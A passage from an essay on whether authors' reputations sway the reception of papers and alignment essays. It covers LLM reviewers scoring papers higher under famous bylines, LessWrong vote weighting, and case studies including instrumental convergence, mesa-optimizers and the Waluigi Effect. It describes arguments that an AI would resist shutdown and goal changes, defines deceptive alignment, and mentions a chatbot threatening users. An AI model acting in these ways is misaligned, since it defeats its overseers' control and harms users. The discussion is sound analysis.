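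So the gap is probably real, but if area chairs were swayed by fame, one would expect the most famous institutions to gain the most. Institutions ranked 11th to 25th had an advantage of 1.7 points over those outside the top 25, while the top ten had an advantage of only 0.5. The preprint pattern has the same weakness as in Zhao's study, since authors decide whether to post. Even when a preprint existed, the area chair may not have seen it.

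The effects at ICLR are far smaller than the one Huber and colleagues found. Part of the reason must be that the finance reviewers saw the name on the manuscript, while ICLR reviewers had to have come across it somewhere else. Another part is that the gap in reputation was smaller at ICLR, where the comparison was with researchers at universities outside the top 25 rather than with a novice who had 42 citations. Hiding names seems to remove most of the effect even when some reviewers learn them anyway.

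### AI reviewers and the stated author

An AI model can review the same paper four times under different author lines without noticing the repetition, as a human referee would, because it starts each review afresh. Zhao and colleagues used this to keep the text fixed while changing the author. They had five models from Anthropic and OpenAI rate 600 of the ICLR submissions, each with no author line and then with an author of low, middle or high reputation. The low-reputation author was "a less established researcher with limited prior publications". The high-reputation author was a well-known senior researcher with over 100,000 citations.

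All of the five models except GPT-5.6 Sol rated the same paper higher when the named author was eminent, by 0.2 to 0.6 points. Claude Opus 5 rated it 0.5 points higher. The average effect is uncertain because Zhao and colleagues report 0.32 points in one comparison and 0.18 in another for what should be the same settings.

The models were fairly weak judges of the papers, with ratings that correlated at only about 0.35 with those of the human reviewers and bunched towards the middle of the scale. Weak judges have good reason to rely on the author's record, but they should rely on it less after seeing more of the paper. The eminent author's advantage averaged 0.39 points when the models had only the abstract, and was still 0.32 when they had the whole main text. Apparently the models either gained little from the extra pages or responded to the description of the author for some other reason.

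This experiment isolates the effect of the byline better than the conference records do, though it measures the effect on AI models. That effect matters too, because researchers increasingly use AI to help write reviews. Someone who asks a model whether an alignment essay's argument holds would be wise to delete the byline first.

### Testing whether outsiders faced a higher bar

An area chair who accepts fewer papers from outside the top institutions might be holding them to a higher standard, or might have noticed weaknesses that the reviewers' scores missed. Economists use the outcome test to distinguish these explanations. For instance, if police search drivers from one group on weaker evidence, they should find contraband less often in those searches. Similarly, if area chairs demand more of outsiders, the outsiders' accepted papers should do better afterwards than other accepted papers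 with the same scores. The outsiders' rejected papers should also include some good work.

Averages can make this test misleading. Suppose a chair accepts every paper worth at least 5, whoever wrote it. One group's accepted papers are worth 5, 6 and 10, and another's are worth 5, 5 and 6. The first group's papers will do better on average, although both groups faced the same bar. Ibrahim and colleagues studied borderline papers because only those show where the bar is. They also decided in advance to conclude that there was bias only if chairs accepted a group's papers less often *and* that group's papers then did better.

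The researchers measured the papers' outcomes in five ways, including citations, novelty and, for rejected papers, where they eventually appeared. None of the 27 comparisons met the condition for bias. Among both accepted and rejected papers with the same scores, those from outside the top 25 later received slightly fewer citations than those from the top 25.

An area chair who used an accurate stereotype would also pass this test, so the result doesn't show that the chairs ignored names. Suppose papers from prestigious institutions are worth 7 on average and other papers 4, and a chair with a typical reading error of one point wants to accept papers worth at least 6. Under the same weighting formula as before, the chair should accept a prestigious paper if it reads as a 5.6 or better, and any other paper only if it reads as a 6.9 or better. The papers that barely get in are then worth 6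 on average in both groups and will do equally well later, so the outcome test finds no difference, even though the papers from other institutions had to read 1.3 points better.

The test can detect a chair who exaggerates. If the chair wrongly believed that the outsiders' papers averaged 3, a paper from that group would have to read as a 7.3 to be accepted, and those that just managed it would be worth 6.3 on average. With enough papers, their later success would reveal the exaggeration. The ICLR results are therefore some evidence against a large exaggerated prejudice, but they don't rule out that area chairs recognised authors and drew roughly correct conclusions. Double-blind review is meant to prevent that too, since an outsider's unusually good paper would be marked down because of the group's average.

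Citations are also a poor measure of a paper's worth for this purpose. If researchers cite prestigious institutions more for work of the same quality, outsiders' accepted papers could be better than the rest and still collect fewer citations. Ibrahim and colleagues adjusted for how often the authors had been cited before, but they accept that this may not remove the problem. Simcoe and Waguespack found something similar when they tried a version of the outcome test in their 2009 draft. Other IETF participants cited high-status authors more often, while patents and journal articles from outside the IETF cited high-status and other authors about equally. The IETF participants may have had a better sense of which standards were useful, or they may have cited names they recognized.

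### From refereed papers to alignment essays

None of these experiments used an alignment essay, but the finding that names attract attention seems most likely to apply to alignment forums. Hovland and Weiss pointed out that their students were a captive audience, and a referee who has accepted an invitation is nearly one too. A forum reader, much like an engineer with 80 proposals in the inbox, chooses from a list of titles and authors and can stop reading at any time.

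Names probably also affect how forum readers judge what they read. The finance reviewers had data and established methods to check, yet the author's name still heavily influenced them. Alignment essays give readers less to check, and researchers have no agreed test for the essays' conclusions, so the author's name probably influences forum readers at least as much.

Public discussion could make names matter less on forums than they do in peer review, because forum readers can see each other's objections. Someone may point out an unsupported step in a comment soon after an essay appears, and everyone who reads the comment can then check that step. Huber's reviewers worked alone and had no such help. The benefit depends on somebody capable looking for the flaw, and on others taking the objection seriously even when the commenter is unknown.

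The size of the effect doesn't transfer to alignment writing. Almost every finance researcher respects a Nobel prize, whereas the standing of alignment writers depends on the audience. Yudkowsky's name may help an essay on LessWrong and hurt it among academics who regard him as a crank. An experiment that mixed the two audiences might find no average effect even if nearly every reader had responded to the name. Regular readers may also recognise a prominent writer from the vocabulary and examples, even when the byline is hidden.

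The outcome test is hard to apply in alignment because there is little independent evidence of an essay's success. Machine learning papers later succeed or fail in ways that outside readers can observe, but the obvious later measures of an alignment essay's success are scores and citations from the same small community, whose members know the authors. Events have begun to test some early claims about AI, but they provide a few dozen cases at most, compared with thousands of decisions at ICLR. If forum readers are more lenient towards well-known authors, it will be hard to establish whether those authors have earned that leniency.

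A direct experiment would be fairly cheap. Researchers could write two versions of an unfamiliar essay, one that supports the fourth step of its argument and one that doesn't, and show each version under a well-known author's name, with that author's consent, or under a new name. They would ask readers to list any unsupported steps before giving a probability for the conclusion. If readers noticed the gap equally often under both names but gave the conclusion a higher probability under the well-known one, they might reasonably be assuming that an experienced author had an answer. If instead 60% noticed the gap under the new name and only 35% under the well-known one, the well-known name would have made them read less carefully.

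## Does forum voting favour writers who are already known?

Votes on LessWrong affect how long a post stays prominent. If readers vote more generously for authors they recognise, those authors get more readers, some of whom also vote. The site also gives established users stronger votes, which may count towards their own new posts.

### What a vote is worth

Readers can upvote or downvote a post, and can make either vote a strong one by holding the button down. The number of points a vote adds or removes depends on the voter's karma, which is the running total of the points other users have given their posts and comments. The site's vote table, by jimrandomh and others, has sixteen levels, including these:

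| Voter's karma | Normal vote | Strong vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 6 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 9 |
| 25,000 | 2 | 10 |
| 100,000 | 2 | 13 |
| 500,000 | 2 | 16 |

A strong vote from a user with 25,000 karma can add as many points as votes of any kind from ten new users. According to the *LessWrong FAQ*, this weighting is meant to give people who have earned the community's respect and trust more influence than new sign-ups.

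These rules give more weight to votes cast by high-karma users, which helps known authors only if high-karma users like those authors' posts more than other readers do. That seems likely, since many high-karma users have read each other's posts for years. But experienced users may be better at spotting a weak argument by a famous author.

Karma also measures how much someone has written. A user can reach 25,000 karma with 250 posts scoring 100 each or 2,500 comments scoring 10 each. In *LW Update 2018-07-01* (2018), a developer worried that people could "grind karma" just by being active, because readers are reluctant to downvote.

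According to the FAQ, people should upvote what they want to see more of, so an upvote doesn't necessarily mean that the voter finds the argument sound. Someone who finds a gap in a well-known author's essay but hopes for a sequel can upvote the essay without breaking any rule. Comments have a separate vote for agreement, so readers can upvote a useful comment that they think is wrong.

### A new post's first hours

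A new post's starting score may depend on its author's karma. The July 2018 update reduced users' automatic votes on their own comments to normal votes, but kept those on their own posts strong. The developers planned to limit strong votes further, so the default for posts may have changed since. If it hasn't, a newcomer's post starts with 1 point, and a post by someone with 25,000 karma starts with 10.

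The site's "Latest" list then sorts posts by karma and age. *Thoughts on developing a frontpage Recommendation algorithm for LW* gives the rule as

score = karma / (age + b)^a

LessWrong took the rule from Hacker News, a technology news site. According to *How Hacker News ranking really works* (2013), Hacker News sets b to 2 hours and a to 1.8. It also subtracts one vote from each story, which cancels the submitter's own, whereas LessWrong uses all of a post's karma.

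Hacker News's values show how much the automatic vote could matter, though LessWrong may use different ones. Even if nobody else votes on the veteran's post, it will rank above a newcomer's brand-new post for about its first five hours. After that, the effect depends on how many votes each post gets. Suppose both posts are published at the same moment and the newcomer's gets one normal vote, worth 2 points, every hour. The veteran's gets either the same votes or, because it is higher on the page, twice as many.

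| Hours since publication | Newcomer | Veteran, same votes | Veteran, twice the votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 7 | 16 | 22 |
| 6 | 13 | 22 | 34 |
| 12 | 25 | 34 | 58 |

If position makes no difference to voting, the veteran's lead stays at 9 points and matters less as the scores rise. If position doubles the votes, the lead reaches 33 points within twelve hours, even though readers of either post are equally likely to vote for it. Higher karma also keeps a post visible for longer. With these values, a post nearly nineteen hours old ranks level with a twelve-hour-old post that has half its karma.

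The Latest list now fills only half of the default front page for logged-in users. *Enriched tab is now the default LW Frontpage experience for logged-in users* explains that a recommendation engine chooses the other half based on what each reader has clicked on, read and voted for. The developers set it to draw half of its choices from posts more than a year old and only a fifth from the past month. About 60% of the places are therefore open to new posts. The rest go to older posts, so someone who has written for ten years can appear in places that a newcomer can't. If readers click on familiar names, the engine will also learn to recommend those authors' posts, even if it has no data on who is famous.

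Other features also affect who gets read. Moderators promote about three posts a week as "curated" and email them to subscribers, who numbered more than 30,000 in January 2025. Typically more than half of them open the email, so a moderator's decision could easily matter more to a newcomer than the first few votes. The site also began boosting posts about rationality and about how the world works by default when AI seemed likely to crowd out everything else, which puts alignment essays at a disadvantage whoever writes them. By contrast, *LessWrong Feed [new, now in beta]* describes a feed that is more likely to show readers the authors they follow.

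### Karma that produces more karma

A user whose posts score well gets stronger votes and can use them to help like-minded authors, who may return the favour. The EA Forum copied this voting system from LessWrong. Howard (2025), in *Poll*, worried that it leads to groupthink and asked EA Forum users whether it does more harm than good.

One commenter imagined two factions of 67 and 33 people who upvote only their own side. The larger faction's posts get twice as many votes. If vote strength rose in proportion to karma, that faction's votes would soon be twice as strong too, so its posts would get four times as many points, then eight times, and so on.

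Under LessWrong's table, karma adds little to a larger faction's advantage, because the weight of a strong vote grows much more slowly than karma. Suppose one faction has 67 members with 10,000 karma each, and another has 33 members with 5,000 each. Their strong votes are worth 9 and 8 points. If everyone strongly upvotes their own faction's post, the larger faction's post gets 67 × 9 = 603 points and the smaller faction's gets 33 × 8 = 264. The ratio is 2.3, compared with 2.0 if all votes had equal weight.

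How often people cast strong votes may matter more than how much karma they have. Another commenter described a post with nine normal upvotes worth 2 points each and three strong downvotes worth 9, 8 and 7 points. Three-quarters of the voters upvoted it, but its score is −6. Those nine people could have outvoted the other three by using strong votes, but they had no way of knowing they needed to.

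Defenders of karma-weighted voting said that it helps keep moderation manageable and that high-karma users tend to have good taste in posts. A critic replied that high karma mostly goes to people who comment a lot in the forum's usual tone. Neel Nanda, an alignment researcher, pointed out that equal votes would help only if some valuable posts that now score badly would then score well. He thought the current system was better at selecting for quality and that any penalty for dissent was probably small.

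Others said that controversial posts still regularly change people's minds there. This is some evidence against severe groupthink, but people who disliked the voting system may have left, as one commenter said he largely had. The forums could test the effect of vote weighting by recounting old votes at one point each and comparing the rankings. If newcomers' posts rose, the weighting would have been holding them back. If they didn't, readers could still be favouring known authors, but the extra weight of established users' votes would not explain it.

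### What an early vote does to later ones

An automatic vote could also help a post by changing how readers judge it. In *Social influence bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) tested whether users of a news site similar to Reddit follow the votes they can see. Over five months, they randomly altered the ratings of 101,281 comments, according to MIT News.

An artificial upvote made users 32% more likely to give a comment a positive rating and raised its final score by 25% on average. Artificial downvotes had no matching effect because other users corrected them. The increase came partly from changed opinions and partly from more people voting. The effect depended on the topic and on whether people were looking at the opinions of friends or enemies.

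The comments had received their extra votes at random, so better writing can't explain the difference. The effect could be larger on LessWrong, because a higher score also gives a post a more prominent position and could start an information cascade. But an automatic vote is weaker evidence than a stranger's, and LessWrong's readers can discount it, because they can hover over a score of 10 and see that it came from one vote.

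Some LessWrong users also vote to bring a post to the score they think it deserves. In the discussion of the July 2018 update, one user said that if two comments each deserved about 10 points, but one had 10 and the other had 18, they might strongly downvote the second and leave the first alone. If everyone voted this way, the veteran's nine-point head start would disappear. The head start would stay at nine points if everyone ignored the current score, and it would grow if people copied earlier votes. A high score can also attract critics. One user admitted to looking harder for flaws in popular posts because finding one there earns more status.

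The pseudonymous writer Gwern looked for a similar effect on LessWrong. In February 2012, another user had noticed that many of the highest-scoring posts had a first comment that began with "Upvoted", and suspected that these comments were attracting votes. *LW anchoring experiment* describes how Gwern tested this with the help of other authors. After publishing a post, the author flipped a coin to decide whether to leave praise or criticism from a second account. The comments were deliberately vague, such as "Upvoted; just enough math" or "Downvoted; not enough math", and the second account didn't vote on the post. Gwern recorded each post's karma a month later.

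The eight posts with planted praise averaged 44 points, and the nine with planted criticism averaged 21. Much of the difference came from one post by Scott Alexander, which scored 120. Without it, the posts with praise averaged 33. Chance alone would produce a difference at least as large about 11% of the time with that post included and 20% without it.

The result is suggestive at best. One of Gwern's statistical models made the effect look almost certain, but it assumed far less variation in score among posts with the same kind of comment than there was. Posts with planted criticism, for example, had scores from 9 to 45.

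Gwern doubted that a difference of about ten points matters in practice. It might matter under the current ranking rule, because a post with 33 points can rank level with a 21-point post even when it is nearly a third older. This would help known authors if the first people to comment on their posts tend to praise them. That may be more likely for someone with many friends on the site, but Gwern assigned praise and criticism at random and didn't test the effect of the author's name.

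LessWrong's readers scored the planted criticism much lower than the planted praise. The critical comments averaged about −6 points, while the favourable ones stayed near zero. The two kinds of comment were equally empty, so readers seem to have been more willing to challenge an unsupported attack than unsupported praise. Muchnik and colleagues had found a similar asymmetry in votes.

### Votes on comments with hidden names

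Three members of that team later helped to run an experiment that randomly hid commenters' names from some readers of a news site (Taylor, Muchnik and colleagues, 2023, *Identity effects in social media*). It lasted 89 weeks and covered more than 6,400 readers and nearly 350,000 comments by 3,725 people (MIT Sloan, 2022). Taylor (2014) wrote in an earlier summary, *New Working Paper*, that for any given comment, about 5% of readers saw no name.

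Showing commenters' names helped those whose earlier comments had scored well and hurt those whose earlier comments had scored badly. It affected both who voted and what voters thought of the comment. People also voted faster when they could see a name, which Taylor and colleagues took as a sign that voters were using a mental shortcut.

The most widely quoted results are that names accounted for 28% to 61% of certain differences in voting. Chand, Weiß and Gutzeit (2024), in *A Comment on Identity Effects in Social Media*, reanalysed the data and set out how the team calculated those percentages. When readers could not see the name, each step up in a commenter's reputation raised upvoting by 0.424 units. Showing the name added another 0.163. The name's share of the total is therefore

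0.163 / (0.163 + 0.424) = 28%

For downvotes the share was 61%. Chand and colleagues got 26% and 60% when they ran the original analysis again.

MIT Sloan's press release wrongly described the higher figure as the share of all variation in voting. The whole model explained only about 7% of the variation in upvotes and 4% in downvotes. Most of what decides whether someone votes for a comment is unrelated to the author's reputation, visible or not.

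Nearly three-quarters of the link between reputation and upvotes remained when readers couldn't see the commenter's name, apparently because people with better records wrote comments that readers liked more. Similarly, at the machine learning conference ICLR, authors at prestigious institutions kept most of their advantage when no preprint identified them. But the model adjusts for each commenter's average popularity, so the 28% that disappeared when names were hidden mainly reflects changes in one person's reputation over time, rather than a famous author's whole advantage over a newcomer.

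It is also unclear how well the result applies to alignment essays. A comment on a news site takes seconds to read, and its readers may know only the commenter's username. LessWrong readers spend longer on a post and often know a lot about its author. The extra time can help them judge the text better, but knowing the author also gives them stronger expectations about what it will contain.

No study found so far isolates the effect of an author's name on LessWrong votes. The site could copy Taylor's method by hiding the name from a random 5% of readers. If 10% of readers upvote a well-known author's posts when they see the name, and 8% would without it, about 1,500 readings with the name hidden would give the site a good chance of detecting the difference. Thirty posts with 1,000 readers each would provide that many.

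### Karma and the 2018 Review

LessWrong has compared some posts' early karma with a later vote. In its 2018 Review, users voted on the best posts of that year after having had time to see which ideas lasted. If karma had measured lasting value well, the posts with the most karma should have done best in the Review.

The correlation between karma and Review votes was 0.36, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. It rose to 0.43 when one post was excluded that, according to a commenter, people had voted down because of its author. Karma therefore accounts for only 13% to 18% of the variation in Review votes.

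The relationship looked fairly steady up to about 150 karma and much weaker above that. One user saw this as weak evidence that popular posts attracted votes simply because they were popular. But until June 2018 every vote counted at the voter's full strength, which could also have inflated the highest scores. The comparison covers only about 74 posts, which users had already singled out as worth considering. Including weak posts would probably have raised the correlation.

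The Review also wasn't independent of the original votes. People tended to vote on posts they had read, and they were more likely to have read high-karma posts because those had stayed on the front page longer. They could also still see who had written each post. If a mediocre essay got extra votes in 2018 because its author was famous, the same could have happened in the Review, and the correlation between the two would have made the original votes look justified.

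The post that was voted down shows that being known can also hurt. Taylor's experiment found the same for commenters with poor reputations.

### Whether to hide names and scores

LessWrong users have been trying to remove the influence of authors' names and scores since the site's first year. In 2009 one of them wrote the "anti-kibitzer", a browser tool that hid both. Its creator soon found that some comments he had taken for Yudkowsky's were by other people, and that some good arguments came from users he had been too quick to dismiss as trolls.

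Later versions gave each hidden author a coloured bar, so readers could follow a conversation without knowing who was in it. LessWrong now has an account setting that hides usernames until the reader points at them. One user who turned it on soon after joining lost much of their motivation to read anything and switched it off about a week later.

Seeing an author's name can also make someone read more critically. One early user left names visible because a particular author made very good points but sometimes skipped over serious complications. These were hard to notice in the text, and the name reminded the user to look for them. Another user valued names because people sometimes take an unwelcome opinion seriously only when it comes from somebody they respect.

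These tools affect only the people who choose to use them. *[Meta] anonymous merit or public status* proposes making every post anonymous for some weeks and either allowing votes only during that time or counting later votes separately. If known authors still scored as well as before, their names had probably not been winning them votes.

A fall in well-known authors' scores would be harder to interpret, because fewer people might open their posts, so one commenter wanted to adjust for views. The commenter also pointed out that many posts continue the same author's earlier work and are hard to judge without it. They thought that high-status authors on LessWrong mostly do write high-quality posts. That would make names a useful guide to quality, but it wouldn't help a newcomer whose post is better than readers expect.

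Anonymity could also discourage good writing. *Modesty and diversity* notes that people write well partly because others will think better of them for it. A commenter replied that some people stay silent because they are afraid of being publicly wrong, and that hiding names would free them to write.

In *LessWrong Shows You Social Signals Before the Comment*, the alignment researcher Alex Turner points out that LessWrong displays a comment's author first, in bold, followed by its karma, its agreement score and finally its text. He wants readers to see the text before the author's name and other people's votes, so he suggests moving the name and scores to the bottom and hiding the scores for the first hour.

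Habryka, one of the site's developers, replied that he reads perhaps 10% of what he scrolls past and needs some way to choose. He called the username possibly the most important sign of quality. The username also tells readers whether a reply comes from the author of the post or from someone who has already commented in the thread. Turner answered that readers could glance down at the score and then return to the text, but Habryka thought this would be too slow for long comments.

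Habryka and Turner partly agreed about where to show scores. Habryka thought they often belong at the bottom, and had already put them there in LessWrong's feed, where comments are short enough for readers to see the top and bottom together. Turner came to accept leaving karma at the top, as long as the agreement score moved to the bottom. He worried more about people copying each other's agreement than about their using karma to choose what to read.

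Habryka also wanted to see scores because he often upvotes posts that he thinks people have downvoted unfairly, and he needs the total to find them. He said early downvotes can do lasting damage because a post that falls to −5 disappears by default even from the page that lists all posts. A single strong downvote from somebody with 1,000 karma would take a newcomer's post from its starting score of 1 to −5, while a veteran's post that starts at 10 would still have 4 points.

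One commenter suggested testing Turner's design on some readers first. Habryka said he had spent hundreds of hours on such tests and learned basically nothing useful from them.

Some readers need authors' names to choose what to read, but not all of them need the names when they vote. Another commenter suggested weighting votes differently if the voter hadn't seen the scores. Taylor and colleagues simulated a related idea, in which a site also ranks comments by votes from people who couldn't see the author's name, and found that it could improve the quality of what readers saw. LessWrong could start with votes from users who already hide usernames, but those users chose that setting and may not vote like everyone else. Hiding names from a small random group would avoid that problem and still let most readers choose by name.

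## Do alignment ideas succeed or fail apart from their authors?

Until a forum hides authors' names at random, the nearest substitute is to study cases where a famous writer and a less famous one happened to publish much the same idea a few years apart, or where a writer with no reputation found a large audience. Nobody held the text fixed in these cases, so comparisons should account for what else changed along with the name.

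### Basic drives and instrumental goals

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that almost any sufficiently advanced AI would try to protect itself, acquire resources, improve its own abilities and stop people from changing its goals, unless its designers took care to prevent this. Even a machine built only to play chess might resist anyone who tried to switch it off, because it can't win games while it is off. Omohundro posted the paper in November 2007, and it came out the following February in the proceedings of the first conference on artificial general intelligence.

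Bostrom made much the same argument in *Superintelligence* in 2014. He credited Omohundro, but used the term "instrumental goals" for goals that help with almost any other goal, and called the general claim "instrumental convergence". Yudkowsky was using Bostrom's label by March 2016, when he listed parts of the case for AI risk and asked the economist Bryan Caplan which ones he denied. Caplan (2016) agreed that AIs are not automatically nice, but said the rest of the first item had too much jargon for him to know whether he agreed. People who worried about AI had adopted the new vocabulary, but it did not always help outsiders follow the argument.

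Bostrom was an Oxford professor and the better-known author, so his version may have spread because of his name. But at least four other things had changed:

- Bostrom wrote a whole book for general readers, while Omohundro wrote a short paper for a small new conference.
- Bostrom dealt with an obvious objection. Mark Waser had argued in 2008 that highly intelligent systems would tend towards ethical behaviour. Bostrom argued separately that a system of any intelligence could have almost any goal.
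- The word "drive" suggests an urge. Omohundro's argument is about what would be useful to a machine, which "instrumental goal" describes better.
- By 2014 AI was visibly improving, and several famous people praised the book.

Omohundro's paper didn't disappear either. EA Forum's *Basic AI drive* records that Carl Shulman wrote about it for MIRI in 2010, and the entry still uses Omohundro's term and cites him as its source. A critic of the idea, writing in Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around “basic AI drives”* (2018), found the paper through an article in Vox and noted that Bostrom's book mentions it. Later and more popular writing also sent readers back to the original, whereas the Matthew effect would predict that the more famous author takes the credit.

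Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research and more eminent than either of them, had already had part of the idea. He speculated that a machine trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis might use up the Earth to build supercomputers. His fame didn't make the remark a research topic. Omohundro developed the thought into a general argument, listing drives that others could dispute one at a time.

### From optimization daemons to mesa-optimizers

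A second idea spread most widely under the names of less famous people. According to this idea, a training process that selects an AI for good performance could produce a system that pursues some other goal. Similarly, evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but humans have goals of their own, and many decide not to have children.

Wei Dai raised a similar idea on a mailing list on 31 December 2003, according to LessWrong Wiki's *Optimization daemons*. An article with that title appeared around 2016 on Arbital, a website Yudkowsky helped start. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced ML Systems* credits the article to Yudkowsky in its references. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, wrote two posts on the subject in February 2017. She opened *Are daemons a problem for ideal agents?* by saying that she was mostly restating comments Paul Christiano had written elsewhere.

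The version that lasted came in June 2019, when Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues published *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They called the training process the "base optimizer". A trained system is a "mesa-optimizer" if it itself searches for outputs or plans that score well on some internal objective. "Inner alignment" is the problem of making that internal objective match the one used in training, and "outer alignment" is the problem of making the training objective match what the programmers want.

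"Risks from Learned Optimization" uses a maze to illustrate the difference between the goal a system is trained on and the goal it learns. Suppose every door in training is red, and the system is rewarded for reaching a door. It may learn to look for doors or for red things, since training rewards both equally. In a new maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors, a system that learned to look for red things will skilfully go to the wrong place. A system might also understand the training objective and satisfy it only as a means to some other end, which the paper calls "deceptive alignment".

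Hubinger and colleagues wrote in a footnote that the older framework of "optimization daemons" was potentially misleading and that they hoped to replace it. They largely succeeded. In a 2023 list of the hundred LessWrong posts from 2022 that other posts linked to most heavily, four titles contain "inner alignment", "inner and outer alignment" or "deceptive alignment", and none contains "daemon".

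If uptake had depended on reputation, Yudkowsky's 2016 article should have had more influence than *Risks from Learned Optimization*, because he was far better known than the paper's main authors. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues list four of the paper's five authors as equal contributors in the version they posted on the Alignment Forum. Evan Hubinger was early in his career. When AXRP (2021), a podcast on AI risk, interviewed him twenty months after the paper came out, he was a research fellow at MIRI and had previously interned at OpenAI under Christiano.

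The paper was also much more useful to readers than the earlier discussion, which was scattered over a mailing list, an online encyclopedia and comments on other people's posts. It defined its terms, ended with a glossary, and discussed which tasks and training methods make mesa-optimizers more likely. Hubinger and colleagues were more careful with the comparison to evolution, which they offered as an evocative analogy and backed with separate arguments.

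But the paper had help from people with standing. MIRI supported the research, and the people who commented on drafts included Christiano, Jan Leike, Rohin Shah, Carl Shulman and Toby Ord. Readers could see these names on the first page, and the comments presumably improved the argument too. Also, more people were working on neural networks in 2019 than in 2016, so more people had a use for the terms.

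Clear writing and good timing could explain the success of both *Superintelligence* and the 2019 paper, but the author's fame could explain only that of *Superintelligence*. This is some evidence that a well-organised argument can displace a famous writer's version, at least when the writer's own organisation supports the replacement.

### "Simulators"

In September 2022, a writer using the pseudonym Janus posted *Simulators*, a very long essay on LessWrong about language models such as GPT-3. Early alignment theorists had mostly imagined AIs that pursue goals, carry out commands or answer questions. Janus (2022) argued that a model trained to predict text is a different kind of system. It can continue a story about a smuggler or a saint without sharing either character's aims.

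Janus called GPT a "simulator" and the characters it produces "simulacra", and compared the model to the laws of physics. A student's brain obeys those laws, but when the student fails an exam, we attribute the failure to the student rather than to physics. Similarly, a wrong answer from GPT may belong to the character it is currently producing, and another prompt may produce a character who answers correctly.

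Janus wrote under a pseudonym with no degree or job title attached, but had connections in the alignment field. Janus did the work at Conjecture, an alignment company, and thanked Hubinger and seven other people for comments on drafts. LessWrong's curated podcast released a nearly two-hour reading of the work on 5 September. In January 2023 Scott Alexander explained the idea to a much wider readership in Astral Codex Ten's *Janus Simulators*, which the SSC Podcast (2023) also carried. Alexander's reputation gave his readers a reason to take Janus seriously.

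By December 2023 the post had 612 karma, and 127 other posts linked to it, according to *2022 (and All Time) Posts by Pingback Count*. Among LessWrong posts from 2022, only Yudkowsky's "AGI Ruin" had more links, with 158. Links are better evidence of use than karma, because someone has to write a post to add one. But people also link to posts they disagree with, and a widely read post has more chances to attract links.

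When LessWrong users later reconsidered posts from 2022 in the site's review, "Simulators" placed third in the nomination vote, according to RobertM (2023) in *The LessWrong 2022 Review*. After users had written reviews, it finished 15th of 168 posts in the final vote (*Voting Results for the 2022 Review*). Yudkowsky wrote the top two posts, and the second, "Death with Dignity", had offered little new argument.

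Habryka raised a serious objection during the review period. He thought the essay's core thesis was wrong and that many people had drawn confident, mistaken conclusions from it. Part of his argument concerned hashes, which are codes that a computer can easily calculate from a text but can't easily turn back into it. If a web page shows a hash followed by the original text, the person who made the page had the text first and calculated the hash from it. A model that predicts the page in order gets the hash first, so it couldn't work out the text by simulating that person.

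Davis, another LessWrong user, replied that Habryka had missed the point. Davis agreed that language models are predictors and probably don't work by running a simulation step by step. He said Janus might have chosen a better word, but had still noticed something that Bostrom's 2014 categories of oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools left out. Other defenders said that Janus was describing how text develops as the model adds to it, and claiming almost nothing about what happens inside the model.

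So the essay's terms had spread among people who did not agree on what its main claim was. A vague claim may spread more easily than a precise one, because each reader can adopt the version they find plausible. The drop from third to 15th may reflect Habryka's criticism, but the two votes had different rules, so the positions aren't strictly comparable.

Janus's next well-known post, "Mysteries of mode collapse", came out two months after "Simulators". Janus was better known by then, but the post got 279 karma and 32 links and came 97th in the final vote. Reputation can't explain why the earlier post did better, so the subject, the quality of the argument or luck must have made a large difference.

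### "The Waluigi Effect"

In March 2023, Cleo Nardo used Janus's theory to explain why chatbots sometimes behave in exactly the way their makers tried to prevent. *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* (Nardo, 2023) is named after the villainous counterpart of Luigi in Nintendo's video games. It suggested that training a model to play a polite character makes the rude opposite easier to bring out. Stories tend to mention rules that somebody breaks, and to pair heroes with villains who reverse their traits. Once the model has a detailed description of the hero, it needs very little extra information to produce the villain.

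Nardo also argued that the change tends to go one way, because a polite reply could come from a rude character who is pretending, while a rude reply shows that the character was never really polite. A long enough conversation should therefore end with the rude character.

Commenters soon tested this claim with a simple model. Suppose Luigi and Waluigi are equally likely at the start, Luigi is always polite, and Waluigi is polite half the time. Each polite reply doubles the odds in favour of Luigi. The chance of ever seeing a rude reply never exceeds 50%, however long the conversation lasts, so Waluigi's appearance isn't inevitable.

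Another commenter pointed out that language models can process only a limited amount of text at once. If only the last ten replies fit, ten polite ones bring the probability of Waluigi down to its minimum of 1 in 1,025. The next reply then always has about a 1 in 2,050 chance of being rude. If Waluigi stays rude once exposed, the change to Waluigi will eventually happen, after roughly 2,000 replies on average. Nardo accepted the point about memory but withdrew the word "inevitable", since a model could also get stuck in some other way, such as repeating the same word for ever.

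Another commenter objected to the essay's conclusion that training models on human feedback could never solve alignment and was probably making catastrophe more likely. The commenter thought this went far beyond the evidence, and noted that some of the models Nardo had cited as evidence had not been trained on human feedback.

The essay still did extremely well. LessWrong's *Waluigi Effect* page lists it with 638 points, and other LessWrong posts were still linking to it in July 2026. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) cited Nardo, called the effect an empirical phenomenon and gave a mathematical account of how it could arise. Such an account can show that the effect is possible, but measuring how often it occurs takes experiments on real models.

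Nardo was not the first to use the name. Know Your Meme's *Waluigi Effect* traces it to tweets on 20 and 21 February 2023 by @repligate, the account of Janus, who also commented on Nardo's draft. The timing also helped, because Microsoft's new Bing chatbot had just been in the news for insulting and threatening people, and Nardo offered an explanation within weeks.

Another post by Nardo about GPT, listed on the same page, scored 145. *Thoughts on the Waluigi Effect*, a critical follow-up from September 2023, scored 10. Its author questioned how far the effect should hold, for example when the desired property is simple and already common in the training data. By then the news had moved on, and the post had no joke of its own. It may also have been less useful, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

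"Simulators" and "The Waluigi Effect" show that a writer can be widely read on LessWrong without a famous name or a credential. Names may still matter there, because both writers knew people whom readers already trusted, and many newcomers don't. Janus, who wrote "Simulators", had Hubinger's comments and then Alexander's essay. Nardo, who wrote "The Waluigi Effect", had Janus's comments and joke.

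### Eight introductions for machine learning researchers

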